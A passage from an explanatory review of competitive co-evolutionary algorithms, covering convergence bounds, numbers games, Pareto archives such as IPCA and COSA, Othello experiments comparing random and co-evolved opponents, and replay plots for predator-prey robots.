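The game must still reach each important position often enough. Benford and Lehre measure how hard a position is to reach by its switchability, s. If a spectator could steer the game to that position by overriding the players' moves, s would be roughly the largest number of overrides the spectator might need under the best plan. When players take one or two coins, the game must land on at least one of the two positions just before the target, so the spectator never needs more than one override. Since every move has probability at least γ, a game reaches the position with probability at least γ^s.

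With a large enough population and a suitable γ, the algorithm finds an optimal strategy with high probability within n^O(s) games, where n is the number of positions and s is the highest switchability of any position. The bound is polynomial if s stays constant as the game grows, and quasi-polynomial (slightly higher than polynomial) if s grows with the logarithm of n. The 2026 journal version lowers the bound for Chomp, in which players take bites out of a chocolate bar, from quasi-polynomial to polynomial.

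The theorem's constants are so large that it requires a population of more than 10¹⁶ for a pile game with 100 positions and at most two moves in each. Benford and Lehre did not try to minimise the constants, and they stress that backward induction solves such games in time proportional to n. Their algorithm also stores moves for every position, which is impossible in games like chess. The theorem does not cover fitness sharing or the hall of fame. The minimum probability γ serves a related purpose by keeping rare moves from disappearing, but it does not preserve whole strategies.

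### Why opponents must be both varied and strong

Benford and Lehre later proved a much tighter bound for the game Reciprocal LeadingOnes. It has n rounds, in which a challenger chooses one of two challenges and a responder chooses one of two answers. The players swap roles only after a wrong answer, and whoever is the responder after the last round wins. The second player starts as the responder, and can guarantee a win only by knowing the right answer to both challenges in every round. Each game tests just one challenge per round, so opponents that always choose the same one test only half of what the second player needs to know.

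For this game, the general theorem gives a bound of order n⁵ log² n games. Benford and Lehre reduced it to n² log³ n by tracking how strategies exploit each other's mistakes, and they proved that the algorithm needs at least on the order of n² log n games. In contrast, an evolutionary algorithm that scores strategies only against uniformly random opponents almost certainly needs exponential time.

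Random opponents are varied but too weak. They answer wrongly half the time, so a strong player who makes an early mistake soon becomes the responder again. With 40 rounds left, the chance that a random opponent answers every remaining challenge correctly is about one in a trillion, so an early mistake has almost no effect on the score. In co-evolution, opponents also learn to answer correctly in the last rounds. A player who loses the responder's role just before those rounds then cannot win it back, and selection begins to act against the mistake that lost it.

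The tighter bound relies on a small addition that keeps the population varied. After each game, the algorithm replaces some of the winner's moves with random ones. For a position with two moves of probability p and 1 − p, it replaces the winner's move with probability c × p × (1 − p), where c is a setting. Replacement is most frequent when the two moves are equally likely and rare once one is much more likely than the other. This prevents the population from settling on early-round moves by chance before those moves affect the result.

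Benford and Lehre compared c = 0.05 with c = 0 in 100 runs per population size, using the best size for each value of c. Setting c to 0.05 reduced the average number of games from 106,000 to 55,300 in Reciprocal LeadingOnes and from 13,800 to 6,200 in Chomp. In a version of Nim in which players take a limited number of coins from one pile, the average fell only from 26,000 to 24,000.

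## Numbers games: hidden loss of quality, and archives that prevent it

Researchers add archives and fitness sharing to keep strategies from getting worse unnoticed, but in games like Go they can hardly observe this decline. In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack made it observable in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* by representing each strategy as a number or a short list of numbers. Researchers can read a strategy's quality directly from its numbers, while the program selects parents only by wins and losses. These numbers games have since been used to study how quality gets lost and to test archives proven to preserve certain abilities.

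### Three rules for comparing numbers

Watson and Pollack defined three games, which differ in how they decide the winner.

| Game | Number that decides | Example | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | The only one | 61 beats 60 | 61 and 60 |
| Focusing | The one in which the two lists differ most | (9, 5, 5) beats (5, 8, 8) | 19 and 21 |
| Intransitive | The one in which they differ least | (2, 5) beats (5, 4) | 7 and 9 |

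In the scalar game, a strategy is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Cartlidge and Bullock used this game, known as counting ones, to study disengagement. In the other two games, a strategy is a list of numbers, and their sum can serve as the strategy's absolute fitness.

The lists in the focusing example differ by 4 in the first place and by 3 in the other two. Only the first place counts, so 9 beats 5, although the losing strategy is better in both other places and has the larger total. This cannot happen with two numbers per list, because the strategy with the larger lead then also has the larger total. With three numbers, the rule can also produce a cycle. For example, (6, 6, 4) beats (2, 9, 7), which beats (5, 5, 10), which beats (6, 6, 4).

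In the intransitive example, (5, 4) and (2, 5) differ by 3 in the first number and by 1 in the second. The smaller difference decides, so (2, 5) wins. By the same rule, (3, 3) beats (2, 5), because their first numbers are closer and 3 is greater than 2. A search that always replaces its champion with a strategy that beats it can therefore go from (5, 4) to (2, 5) to (3, 3), while the sum of the two numbers falls from 9 to 7 to 6. The next winner may be (5, 4) again.

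### Wins that hide a decline

In the university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II*, Noble describes Watson and Pollack's runs, each of which used two populations of 25 strategies. In the scalar game, both populations reached the maximum when every strategy played 15 opponents. When every strategy played only one opponent, the populations repeatedly disengaged.

If the members of a weak population face too few opponents, they may all lose, which leaves selection with no differences to act on. Suppose that each of 25 members has a 2 per cent chance of winning any game. If each plays once, there is a 60 per cent chance that all 25 lose. If each plays 15 times, the chance that all 25 lose every game is about one in 2,000. Five opponents can be enough when neither side has an advantage. In a run by Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge with samples of five, both populations reached 100 ones.

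Such changes are hard to detect from relative fitness. Richter (2015) explains in *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* that relative fitness in a numbers game is the share of sampled opponents with lower absolute fitness. If two populations are evenly matched, the average score is about one half whether their members are at 90 or at 40. Average scores also stay constant when the populations are completely mismatched. Cartlidge plotted both kinds of fitness for a scalar game in which mutation favoured the parasites. While the populations were disengaged, one's average score stayed at the maximum and the other's at the minimum, even though both were losing 1s and therefore absolute fitness.

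Richter suggests measuring the mismatch directly by ranking the strategies once by relative fitness and once by absolute fitness, then comparing the ranks. This is possible only in games where researchers can compute or estimate absolute fitness, which is why they use numbers games.

Watson and Pollack used lists of ten numbers for the focusing game. Noble reports that the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and never produced strategies that were good at all ten. Suppose one population leads by five in the first number and the two are closer in all the others. Only the first number decides games, so selection cannot favour improvements in the others. Meanwhile, mutation tends to lower them. If a number is the count of ones in ten bits and is currently 9, nine out of ten random flips lower it. Once the trailing population catches up in the first number, a different number decides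 games, and both populations may have to relearn it.

This is overspecialisation in its simplest form. Cartlidge compares it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model adapts to quirks of its training data. He also argues that it has no counterpart in biology, because nobody has set a goal that a highly specialised species could miss. Noble describes one remedy, evolving strategies against several kinds of opponents. A crustacean's hard shell, for instance, evolved in response to predators with different ways of breaking it.

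In the intransitive game, also with ten numbers, selection pushed absolute fitness down. Noble stresses that this happened because relative and absolute fitness were opposed, not because of random drift.

A mathematical analysis by Funes and Pujals makes this result more surprising, because it shows that intransitivity alone does not rule out progress. They applied their single-champion search to a two-number version of the game without upper limits. If small mutations are equally likely in all directions, exactly half of the winning mutants have a lower total than their parent. But the other half gain more than the first half lose, so the strategy improves at a constant average speed, about 41 per cent as fast as if the game compared totals.

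If no number can exceed an upper limit of 10, a strategy at (9.9, 9.9) has hardly any room to improve in both numbers. It can still lose to (9.2, 9.95), which gains 0.05 in one number and gives up 0.7 in the other. Funes and Pujals proved that the search approaches the best corner of such a limited space but never reaches it. Watson and Pollack's lists also had upper limits, which probably contributed to the decline, although the proof does not cover their larger populations or longer lists. Funes and Pujals also constructed a deceptive game in which early strategies become almost certain to beat later ones.

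Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, found in experiments that focusing can cause more trouble, even in games without cycles, than intransitivity, which has received much of the blame for failed runs. They also proved that many co-evolutionary problems have the same structure as a numbers game, with each strategy as a point in a space of several dimensions, so these failures can also occur in other games.

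### Every opponent as a separate objective

An average score does not show which opponents a strategy has beaten. Pareto co-evolution keeps this information by treating the result against each opponent as a separate objective, and it ranks one strategy above another only if the first dominates the second.

The table uses a numbers game called COMPARE-ON-ONE, a common benchmark for archives. Each strategy and each test is a list of numbers, here two. To pass a test, a strategy must have a number at least as high as the test's larger number in the same position. For example, a strategy passes test 1 if its first number is at least 4.

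| Strategy | Test 1: (4, 1) | Test 2: (6, 2) | Test 3: (1, 3) | Test 4: (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (7, 2) | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Q = (4, 2) | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| R = (3, 6) | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| S = (5, 4) | pass | fail | pass | fail |

P dominates Q because it passes every test that Q passes, and also test 2. S also dominates Q. None of P, R and S dominates another, so all three survive. Their average scores are equal, so the averages alone would not show that they have different strengths.

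The comparison depends on which tests are available. Test 2 is the only one that P passes and S fails. Without it, S would dominate P, and the program would discard P, which has the highest first number. Without test 4, S would likewise dominate R.

The easy tests matter too. Every strategy that fails test 1 also fails test 2, so a program that stored only the hardest tests would keep tests 2 and 4. S fails both, so P and R would dominate it, and the program would lose the only strategy that can pass both test 1 and test 3. De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* uses a similar example to show that storing only the non-dominated solutions and tests does not prevent loss.

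Pareto selection can help even without a permanent archive. Noble and Watson evolved strategies for Texas Hold'em poker, where a strategy's success depends heavily on its opponents. A program that selected the non-dominated strategies of each generation did better than ordinary co-evolution. One of its strategies never bluffed. Before the shared cards appeared, it bet as much as possible with an ace or a pair and otherwise folded. But Noble notes that one generation gives only a partial and noisy view of the full table of results.

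### An archive that never loses an ability

Rosin, one of the inventors of the hall of fame, had earlier designed an archive with a guarantee. His method looks for a first-player strategy that beats every stored second-player strategy, then for a second-player strategy that beats every stored first-player strategy, and so on. It stalls when success on one test requires failure on another. For example, if no strategy in the table could total more than 9, none could pass both test 2 and test 4, and the search would stop.

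De Jong designed the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) to accept improvements that involve such trade-offs. It calls a new solution useful if no stored solution dominates it and none has exactly the same results. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Generate new solutions and new tests, for example by mutating stored ones.
2. Play the new and stored solutions against the new and stored tests.
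3. Store the new tests that are needed to show that a new solution is useful. If a new test beats a new solution that passes all the stored tests, store both.
4. Store the new solutions that are useful according to the enlarged set of tests.
5. Remove every solution that another stored solution dominates, but keep all the tests.
6. Return to step 1.

De Jong defines monotonic progress by the sets of tests that a single solution can pass. Once a stored solution passes a set of stored tests, some stored solution must always pass that whole set. Every change to the stored solutions must also add one that passes a set no single solution could pass before.

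The archive meets the first condition because it removes a solution only if another dominates it, and the dominating solution passes all the same tests. The tests stay in the archive, so later comparisons always include them. The archive meets the second condition because no older solution passes all the stored tests that a newly accepted solution passes. If one did, it would either dominate the new solution or have the same results, and the archive would have rejected the new one.

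Suppose P, R and S are in the archive with all four tests, and the program generates (6, 4). It passes tests 1, 2 and 3, which no single solution had done before. It dominates P and S and replaces them. But P had a first number of 7, and the archive now contains no first number higher than 6. None of the stored tests requires a 7, so the guarantee still holds even though an ability has been lost. If a test that requires a 7 appears later, the program has to rediscover that ability.

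The guarantee therefore covers only the tests that the archive has stored. It also assumes that every test has a fixed result, pass or fail. In a game that involves luck, a weak solution could replace a strong one after a few lucky wins. The archive also needs unlimited storage, and although it prevents loss of quality, it makes progress only if the rest of the program generates improvements.

In experiments on two intransitive problems, de Jong found that both IPCA and a smaller variant made monotonic progress and did far better than the same search without an archive. The cycle of (5, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3) shows why. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none dominates another and the archive keeps all three. The search can then go round the cycle without losing strategies it has already found.

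### Smaller archives

The smaller variant is the Layered Pareto Coevolution Archive, or LAPCA. It stores the non-dominated solutions as the first layer, the solutions that would be non-dominated without that layer as the second, and so on up to a fixed number of layers. It also keeps the tests that distinguish solutions in the same layer or in neighbouring ones. In the table, P, R and S form the first layer and Q forms the second. LAPCA discards solutions below the last layer, but a single layer can still be large.

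Limiting the number of layers removes the guarantee. De Jong proved this before LAPCA existed, using a sequence of solutions in which each passes every test its predecessors pass, plus one more. As new solutions arrive, the oldest drop out of the bottom layer. Once every remaining solution passes an old test, that test no longer distinguishes between them, so the archive drops it. A newcomer that fails the old test but passes all the current ones can then take over. A long enough sequence leads to such a loss however many layers there are.

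The loss may be rare enough in practice to justify the saving in storage. In *Coevolution Of Neural Networks Using A Layered Pareto Archive*, Monroy, Stanley and Miikkulainen (2006) evolved neural networks to play Pong. Networks evolved with LAPCA played as well as those evolved with a hall of fame, but LAPCA needed much less storage.

MaxSolve, another of de Jong's methods, uses best average instead of Pareto dominance as its criterion. It keeps the solutions that pass the most stored tests and drops any test that none of them passes. According to de Jong, MaxSolve guarantees monotonic progress by this criterion and was more efficient than IPCA on a test problem for a range of settings. A later section describes robot experiments that use a modified version.

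This guarantee does not make best average monotonic in Ficici's sense. In the example from the opening section, A becomes champion again when more opponents like type 1 appear. By then, a program with room for one solution would have replaced A with B. B still passes the same tests as before, so the archive has not become worse, but it no longer holds the best strategy found.

### The cost of many objectives

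IPCA never discards a test, so its archive can grow without limit. Lemczyk (2006), in *Pareto-coevolutionary Genetic Programming Classifier*, applied IPCA to programs that sort data into categories, with the training examples as tests. Lemczyk found that the archives needed a size limit to remain practical and compared several rules for pruning them.

Pareto dominance also becomes less useful for selection as the number of tests grows. Suppose each strategy passes each test independently with probability 1/2. With k tests, the chance that one strategy dominates another is close to (3/4)ᵏ, which is 0.3 per cent for 20 tests and about one in 1.8 million for 50. Nearly every strategy is then non-dominated. Cartlidge adds that finding the set of non-dominated strategies takes a lot of computation, and that the set may hardly change over time. After the run, it is also unclear which member of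 the set to use against which opponent.

Some members may be poor choices against almost any opponent, because a strategy that passes only one test out of 100 survives if no other strategy passes that test. In the intransitive numbers game, even a strategy that is lower in every number than another strategy can survive. For example, (3, 3) beats (2, 9) because their first numbers are closer and 3 is higher than 2, but (4, 8) loses to (2, 9) because their second numbers are closer and 8 is lower than 9. So (4, 8) does not dominate (3, 3), although both of its numbers are higher.

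How serious this is depends on the purpose. A weak specialist can be useful as a parent or an opponent, as competitive fitness sharing also assumes, but a programmer who needs a single good player will usually want a criterion like MaxSolve's. Yo and de Jong's study of nine-cell rows suggests that evaluation is more accurate when it combines both kinds of information, the average score and a measure of how well an individual distinguishes between its opponents.

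Pareto dominance can be used without an archive. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge mention a recent method that accepts offspring only if they dominate their parents against the same opponents. This saves storage, but it rejects a child that gains ten wins and loses one. They also mention rIPCA, an archive method that other researchers used to co-evolve attacks on computer networks and defences against them. The LAPCA archive needed much more computation than virulence adaptation, so an archive is not always the most efficient remedy.

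Simpler archives have a different drawback. Hingston, Ranjeet and colleagues (2012), in *A Multimodal Problem for Competitive Coevolution*, created a numbers game with five equally good strategies. Each strategy is a point on a ring divided into five intervals. Points near a boundary between intervals earn a payoff against about 60 per cent of random opponents, and points in the middle of an interval against about 40 per cent. They ran two populations of 50 for 300 generations, with 60 runs for each method and mutation rate.

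The table shows the best average payoffs against a sample of opponents that favoured strong ones.

| Method | Best average payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | about 0.56 |
| Fitness sharing | about 0.58 |
| Hall of fame | almost 0.58 |
| Both | over 0.59 |

The hall of fame improved play but produced the least varied populations. Adding a form of fitness sharing that penalises strategies close to others on the ring restored the variety, and the combination was also the best at finding all five good strategies. The differences in payoff are small, partly because even a mid-interval strategy earns about 0.4.

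### Looking for a few underlying skills

The calculation with independent tests exaggerates the problem, because many real tests measure the same skill at different levels of difficulty. Tests 1 and 2 in the table both measure the first number, and tests 3 and 4 both measure the second. The four tests therefore fit on two axes:

- First axis: test 1, then test 2.
- Second axis: test 3, then test 4.

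A strategy's position on each axis is the hardest test it passes there. P passes both tests on the first axis and neither on the second, so its position is (2, 0). Q is at (1, 0), R at (0, 2) and S at (1, 1). These positions give the same dominance relations as the full table. In chess, the axes might be skills such as controlling the centre or playing the endgame, though nobody knows them in advance.

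In *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, Jaśkowski and Krawiec built an archive called COSA on this idea. They illustrate it with a small version of Nim that starts with piles of one and three sticks, and in which the player who takes the last stick loses. The game has 144 strategies. After merging those with identical results, six first-player strategies and nine second-player strategies remain, and the second-player strategies serve as the tests. Two axes are enough to represent all nine tests, one with three tests on it and the other with one.

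COSA works out the axes again whenever new strategies arrive:

1. Combine the new solutions and tests with the stored ones. If several have identical results, keep only the oldest.
2. Find the non-dominated solutions.
3. Arrange the tests in as few chains as possible, so that within each chain every solution that fails a test also fails all the harder ones. Each chain is an axis.
4. Choose one test from each axis, as hard as possible, such that a single existing solution passes all the chosen tests.
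5. Add just enough other solutions and tests to preserve the differences among those chosen in steps 2 and 4, and discard the rest.

Jaśkowski and Krawiec prefer older strategies in step 1 because mutation does more harm than good on average, so a newcomer with the same results is more likely to have a weakness that no current test exposes. Step 5 includes the extra individuals because, as de Jong identified, a set of solutions is stable only if the tests that tell them apart are also kept.

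The chains in step 3 are quick to compute but do not always give the smallest number of axes. In the Nim example, this method uses three chains, although two axes are enough. The axes are also based only on the strategies found so far, so they are estimates of the game's real structure.

On COMPARE-ON-ONE, COSA did better than both IPCA and LAPCA by two measures of absolute performance. The problem favours COSA because the problem's tests fall on a few clean axes by design. The result shows that COSA can exploit such a structure where it exists, but not how many games have one small enough to help.

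### Free lunches in choosing a champion

All these archives rest on the assumption that some ways of using game results are better than others. For ordinary search, David Wolpert and William Macready had proved in their "no free lunch" theorems that any two methods that never repeat an evaluation perform equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions. But in 2005 they proved that when co-evolution is used to choose a champion that will then face an opponent, some methods are better than others even when averaged over all possible games.

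A small example shows this. Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and two tests, which gives 16 possible tables of passes and failures. The program may play two games before it names a champion, and it succeeds if the champion passes both tests.

| Method | Tables in which it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Play any two games, but always choose A | 4 of 16 |
| Play A and B against test 1, and choose one that passes | 6 of 16 |
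| Play A against both tests, and choose B if A fails either | 7 of 16 |

The third method succeeds in the four tables where A passes both tests, and in the three of the other twelve where B passes both. It is better than the second because it can confirm that A passes both tests, while the second always leaves one of the champion's results unknown. In ordinary search, one evaluation gives a candidate's whole value, but here the value also depends on games that the program has not played. The choice of games and the rule for naming a champion therefore both matter.

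Averaging over all games gives equal weight to games with no structure, so the theorem does not identify the best method for Go or Nim. But it does remove a general objection to looking for better methods. In 2009, Travis Service and Daniel Tauritz proved that free lunches also exist in Pareto co-evolution. A program can play fewer games by stopping a comparison as soon as its result is certain. For example, once each of two strategies has passed a test that the other failed, neither can dominate the other, whatever the results of further tests.

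## Othello: random opponents against co-evolved ones

A simpler alternative to archives and fitness sharing is to generate opponents at random and replace them every generation. *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (Chong, Tiňo and colleagues, 2012) found that this produced players with a better average result over all opponents than co-evolution did, both in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and in Othello. The finding challenged the idea that strategies learn best from opponents that improve along with them. Later experiments showed, however, that players evolved against random opponents do poorly against strong ones.

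### Estimating an average from a sample

Chong and colleagues call a strategy's average result against all possible opponents its generalisation performance. This is the best-average criterion under another name. If opponent j has probability p(j), the generalisation performance of strategy i is

G(i) = the sum of p(j) × g(i, j) over all opponents j.

Most games have far too many strategies to compute this sum, but a program can estimate it in the way a pollster estimates public opinion. It draws N opponents at random according to p, plays them and averages the results. If a win counts as 1 and anything else as 0, Chebyshev's inequality limits the error for any distribution of results:

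probability of an error of ε or more ≤ 1/(4Nε²).

To be 95 per cent sure that the error is less than one percentage point, the program needs 50,000 opponents. Chong and colleagues reduced this number by using the fact that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The 95 per cent margin of error is then 1.96σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. Since σ is at most 0.5, about 9,600 opponents are enough for a margin of one percentage point, or about 3,500 if the strategy wins 90 per cent of its games. Chong and colleagues used the Berry–Esseen theorem to check how large N must be for the normal approximation to be accurate.

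Neither formula contains the number of possible strategies, so a game with more strategies does not necessarily need a larger sample. However, the formulas cover only the error from random sampling. Even a very precise estimate can be of little use if p gives most of its weight to opponents the player will rarely meet.

### Higher averages without co-evolution

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, they play many rounds and can react to earlier moves. Chong and colleagues used 150 rounds and three levels of cooperation. A strategy consisted of a first move and a reply to each of the nine possible combinations of moves in the previous round. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, few enough to compute the true averages.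 The player with the higher total won, and a tie counted as a loss for both.

Two programs each bred a single population of 50 Othello strategies, keeping the best 25 in every generation and adding 25 mutated copies. In the co-evolutionary program, the strategies played each other. In the other, they played N random opponents, drawn afresh every generation. Over 30 runs, the co-evolved strategies had an average generalisation performance of 0.873, and the worst scored 0.553. With N = 500, the strategies that played random opponents averaged 0.909, and the worst scored 0.889. The quality of the best co-evolved strategy also fluctuated widely during the runs, while with random opponents it fluctuated little or not at all.

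This game is easy to learn by playing random opponents. A player who always defects can never finish with a lower total than the opponent, and Chong and colleagues note that this strategy has the best average. Othello is a harder test. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any opposing discs that they trap in a line between two of their own. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. The table shows the average results of the evolved White players.

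| Opponents used for scoring | Average result against 50,000 random players |
|---|---|
| The 50 members of the population | 0.758 |
| 50 random players | 0.818 |
| 500 random players | 0.860 |
| 5,000 random players | 0.886 |
| 50,000 random players | 0.893 |

The first two rows use the same number of games and the others use ten to a thousand times as many, so the fairest measure of the advantage is the six-point gap between the first two. Results for Black players were similar, with 0.745 for co-evolution and 0.822 for 50 random opponents. Chong and colleagues also tried scoring prisoner's dilemma strategies by a weighted sum of relative fitness and the result against random opponents. Including relative fitness brought no benefit and made quality fluctuate again.

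### Mixing random and evolving opponents

These experiments had only one evolving population. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, added a second one and tested mixtures of evolving and random opponents. They used the same simple kind of Othello player, which assigns a weight wᵢ to each of the 64 squares and rates a position b as

f(b) = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₆₄b₆₄,

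where bᵢ is 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. The player tries out every legal move and picks the one that leads to the highest rating if it is Black, or the lowest if it is White. It does not look any further ahead. A random opponent is a player of the same kind with weights drawn evenly from −10 to 10.

All five methods kept the best 25 of 50 strategies and added 25 mutated copies. They differed only in the opponents that a strategy had to play:

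- Random only: 50 random players.
- One population: the other members of the population.
- One population, mixed: 25 members of the population and 25 random players.
- Two populations: 50 opponents from a second population.
- Two populations, mixed: 25 opponents from a second population and 25 random players.

The second population evolved to tell strategies apart rather than to beat them. An opponent earned credit for every pair of strategies that got different results against it, and shared that credit with other opponents that separated the same pair. Each contest was two games, so that each player had both colours. Each method had 120 runs of a million games, with 5,000 games in each of 200 generations.

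Jaśkowski and colleagues then compared the final players in two ways. They estimated each player's average result over 50,000 games against random players, and held a tournament in which the 120 players from each method played every player from the other four methods.

| Method | Average result against random players | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Two populations, mixed | 86.4% | 51.3% |
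| One population, mixed | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| One population | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Two populations | 80.0% | 46.2% |

In the first column, both forms of pure co-evolution were about six points behind random opponents, which confirms the earlier finding. But two populations with random opponents did as well as random opponents alone, although they played only half of their games against random players. In the tournament between these two methods, the mixed one won 53.2 per cent of the points. The mixed one-population method was three points behind on average results but beat every other method head to head.

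### Results against stronger opponents

To explain why the two rankings differ, Jaśkowski and colleagues introduced the performance profile, which shows a player's results against opponents of increasing strength. They built it as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 random players.
2. Let each play 1,000 two-game contests against other random players, and use its average result as its strength.
3. Sort the players by strength into 100 groups, each one percentage point wide.
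4. Let the player under study play the members of each group, and plot its average result against their strength.

Steps 1 and 2 took a billion games, but researchers can reuse the groups for any number of players. The profiles showed that players bred only against random opponents were better at beating weak players than strong ones. They did better than the mixed one-population players against opponents with a strength of up to about 68 per cent, and worse against stronger ones. Few random players are that strong, so results against such opponents hardly affect the average.

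None of the 500,000 random players reached a strength of 80 per cent, while the evolved players in the tournament averaged between 80 and 86 per cent. The first profiles therefore included no opponents at the tournament's typical level. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2016) filled this gap in a follow-up paper, *The Performance Profile*, by evolving opponents to be as strong or as weak as possible. Several days of computing on 60 processor cores produced 91,727 opponents with strengths from 3 to 97 per cent.

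The new profiles changed the verdict on the mixed two-population method. In fresh runs, this method and random opponents alone again had the best average results, at about 86 per cent. Against the strongest opponents, however, they were the two worst of the five methods, and both forms of pure co-evolution did significantly better. Players bred only against random opponents also came last in the new tournament, with 47.4 per cent. (In this study, opponents in the second population earned fitness by winning, instead of by telling strategies apart.)

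These profiles still define an opponent's strength as its average result against random players, and the strongest opponents came from a search that scored them against 200 such players. A different kind of strong opponent might therefore produce a different ranking. The evolved opponents might also be unrepresentative of other players of equal strength, so Jaśkowski and colleagues compared them with random players in the groups that contained enough of both. The profiles differed by at most about 1.5 percentage points in Othello, but the comparison stopped at a strength of 78 per cent, below the range where the ranking changed.

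### Is the fault in co-evolution or in the test?

One explanation for Chong and colleagues' result is that co-evolution is a poor way to learn, because populations lose skills and overspecialise. The other is that the test favours training against random opponents. Scoring strategies against random players selects directly for what the test measures, while co-evolution selects for beating the strategies currently in the population.

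The choice of test opponents can change which of two players has the higher average. Suppose one player beats 90 per cent of weak opponents and 30 per cent of strong ones, and another beats 85 per cent of the weak and 60 per cent of the strong. If 5 per cent of opponents are strong, the first player averages 87 per cent and the second about 84 per cent. If more than one opponent in seven is strong, the second has the higher average. The error bounds hold in both cases, because they apply to any distribution of opponents that the program can sample. Chong and colleagues had used a sample of stronger opponents in earlier work, because players are more likely to meet these in competition.

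A hand-made player provides independent evidence that the test is part of the problem. It uses a set of 64 weights, chosen by people, that is a common standard in Othello research. Its average result against random players is 78.7 per cent, slightly below even pure co-evolution. Yet it did better than the mixed one-population players against opponents stronger than about 70 per cent, and its results improved again against the very strongest. As Jaśkowski and colleagues point out, evolution may have produced strategies like this one and dropped them because they did too poorly against mediocre players.

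The test cannot account for all of the benefit of random opponents. Adding them also raised co-evolution's score in the tournament, which included no random players, by about five points with either one or two populations. So pure co-evolution was missing something that helps even against good players. This is puzzling, because random players are too weak to challenge strategies that have evolved for many generations. Jaśkowski and colleagues suggest that random players may prevent forgetting. Like the old champions in a hall of fame, they keep making mistakes that the current population no longer makes. The suggestion is plausible, but neither study tested it.

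In *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents*, Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues (2013) also attribute much of the problem to co-evolution, specifically to cycling among players whose relations are intransitive. They proposed ways to measure cycling in a population and an algorithm that tries to minimise it. They used the algorithm to evolve Othello players of the same 64-weight type and report that it found extremely strong ones. If cycling is the main fault, it can be reduced while still using opponents that evolve.

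The balance between the two explanations also depends on the game. In 2016, Jaśkowski and colleagues repeated their comparison on a prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation, which has about 10⁷⁸ strategies. The mixed one-population method had the best average result, 98.3 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent for random opponents alone and 92.6 per cent for pure one-population co-evolution. It was also the best against opponents of every strength. Against the strongest opponents, the method that used only random opponents did worst, 17 to 26 percentage points behind the others. A mixture can therefore be better than random opponents even on average result, the criterion that favours random opponents, contrary to what Chong and colleagues found with three levels of cooperation.

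Random opponents can be a much worse choice than co-evolved ones when the goal is perfect play, as Benford and Lehre proved for Reciprocal LeadingOnes. A strategy that makes one early mistake in that game is still nearly optimal by the best-average criterion, so their proof does not conflict with the Othello results.

Random opponents also never get harder. Suppose that strategies can beat 99 per cent of random players. Each then has a 60 per cent chance of winning all its games against a sample of 50, and selection cannot distinguish between those that do. This is disengagement again, and random opponents cannot catch up. The 64-weight players are too weak for this to matter much, but other Othello players are much stronger. *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation* (Jaśkowski, 2014) describes a player that rates positions by the patterns of discs on many short sequences of squares.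 It scored above 90 per cent in the Othello League, which ranks players by their results against the standard heuristic. *OLIVAW* (2021) describes a program that learned without human knowledge and also searches ahead. Its developers tested it against a national champion and a former world champion. Jaśkowski and colleagues expect that players based on disc patterns could beat nearly all random opponents, in which case harder opponents would be needed to tell them apart, even with performance profiles.

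## Predator and prey robots: measuring progress and comparing four methods

Researchers could rank Othello players by their results against half a million random players. They can't rank predator and prey robots this way, because a robot with random settings is a very weak opponent and nobody knows how a perfect predator or prey would behave. Researchers therefore store the champions of a run and play them against each other afterwards. In the 1990s, they used such replays to show that robots can improve steadily against their ancestors and still lose to robots evolved with a shorter memory of past opponents. A 2025 comparison of four methods also used replays, and the best method kept no archive.

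### Replaying the champions of a run

Relative fitness can stay flat during either an arms race or a cycle. Suppose the best predator catches the best prey in every odd generation and fails in every even one, so its average success stays at 50 per cent. Contests between contemporaries could give these results whether both sides were improving or alternating between the same few strategies.

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a plot that separates the two cases, called CIAO for "current individual versus ancestral opponents". The program stores the champion of every generation and later tests it against all opposing champions up to its own generation. In the table, a filled circle marks a win for the predator and an open circle a win for the prey. The circles in each row show the results against the prey of generation 1, generation 2, and so on.

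| Predator's generation | Arms race | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ● | ● |
| 2 | ●○ | ●○ |
| 3 | ●●● | ○●● |
| 4 | ●●●○ | ○●●○ |
| 5 | ●●●●● | ●○○●● |
| 6 | ●●●●●○ | ●○○●●○ |
| 7 | ●●●●●●● | ○●●○○●● |
| 8 | ●●●●●●●○ | ○●●○○●●○ |

The last circle in each row shows the contest between contemporaries and is the same in both columns, but the earlier circles differ. In the arms race, every predator catches all the prey from earlier generations. In the cycle, blocks of open circles recur, and the predator of generation 8 cannot catch the prey of generation 1.

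In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano used a fuller version, the master tournament, in which champions also meet opponents from later generations, so the triangle of results becomes a square.

| Predator's generation | Arms race | Prey caught | Cycle | Prey caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ●○○○○○○○ | 1 | ●○○●●○○● | 4 |
| 2 | ●○○○○○○○ | 1 | ●○○●●○○● | 4 |
| 3 | ●●●○○○○○ | 3 | ○●●○○●●○ | 4 |
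| 4 | ●●●○○○○○ | 3 | ○●●○○●●○ | 4 |
| 5 | ●●●●●○○○ | 5 | ●○○●●○○● | 4 |
| 6 | ●●●●●○○○ | 5 | ●○○●●○○● | 4 |
| 7 | ●●●●●●●○ | 7 | ○●●○○●●○ | 4 |
| 8 | ●●●●●●●○ | 7 | ○●●○○●●○ | 4 |

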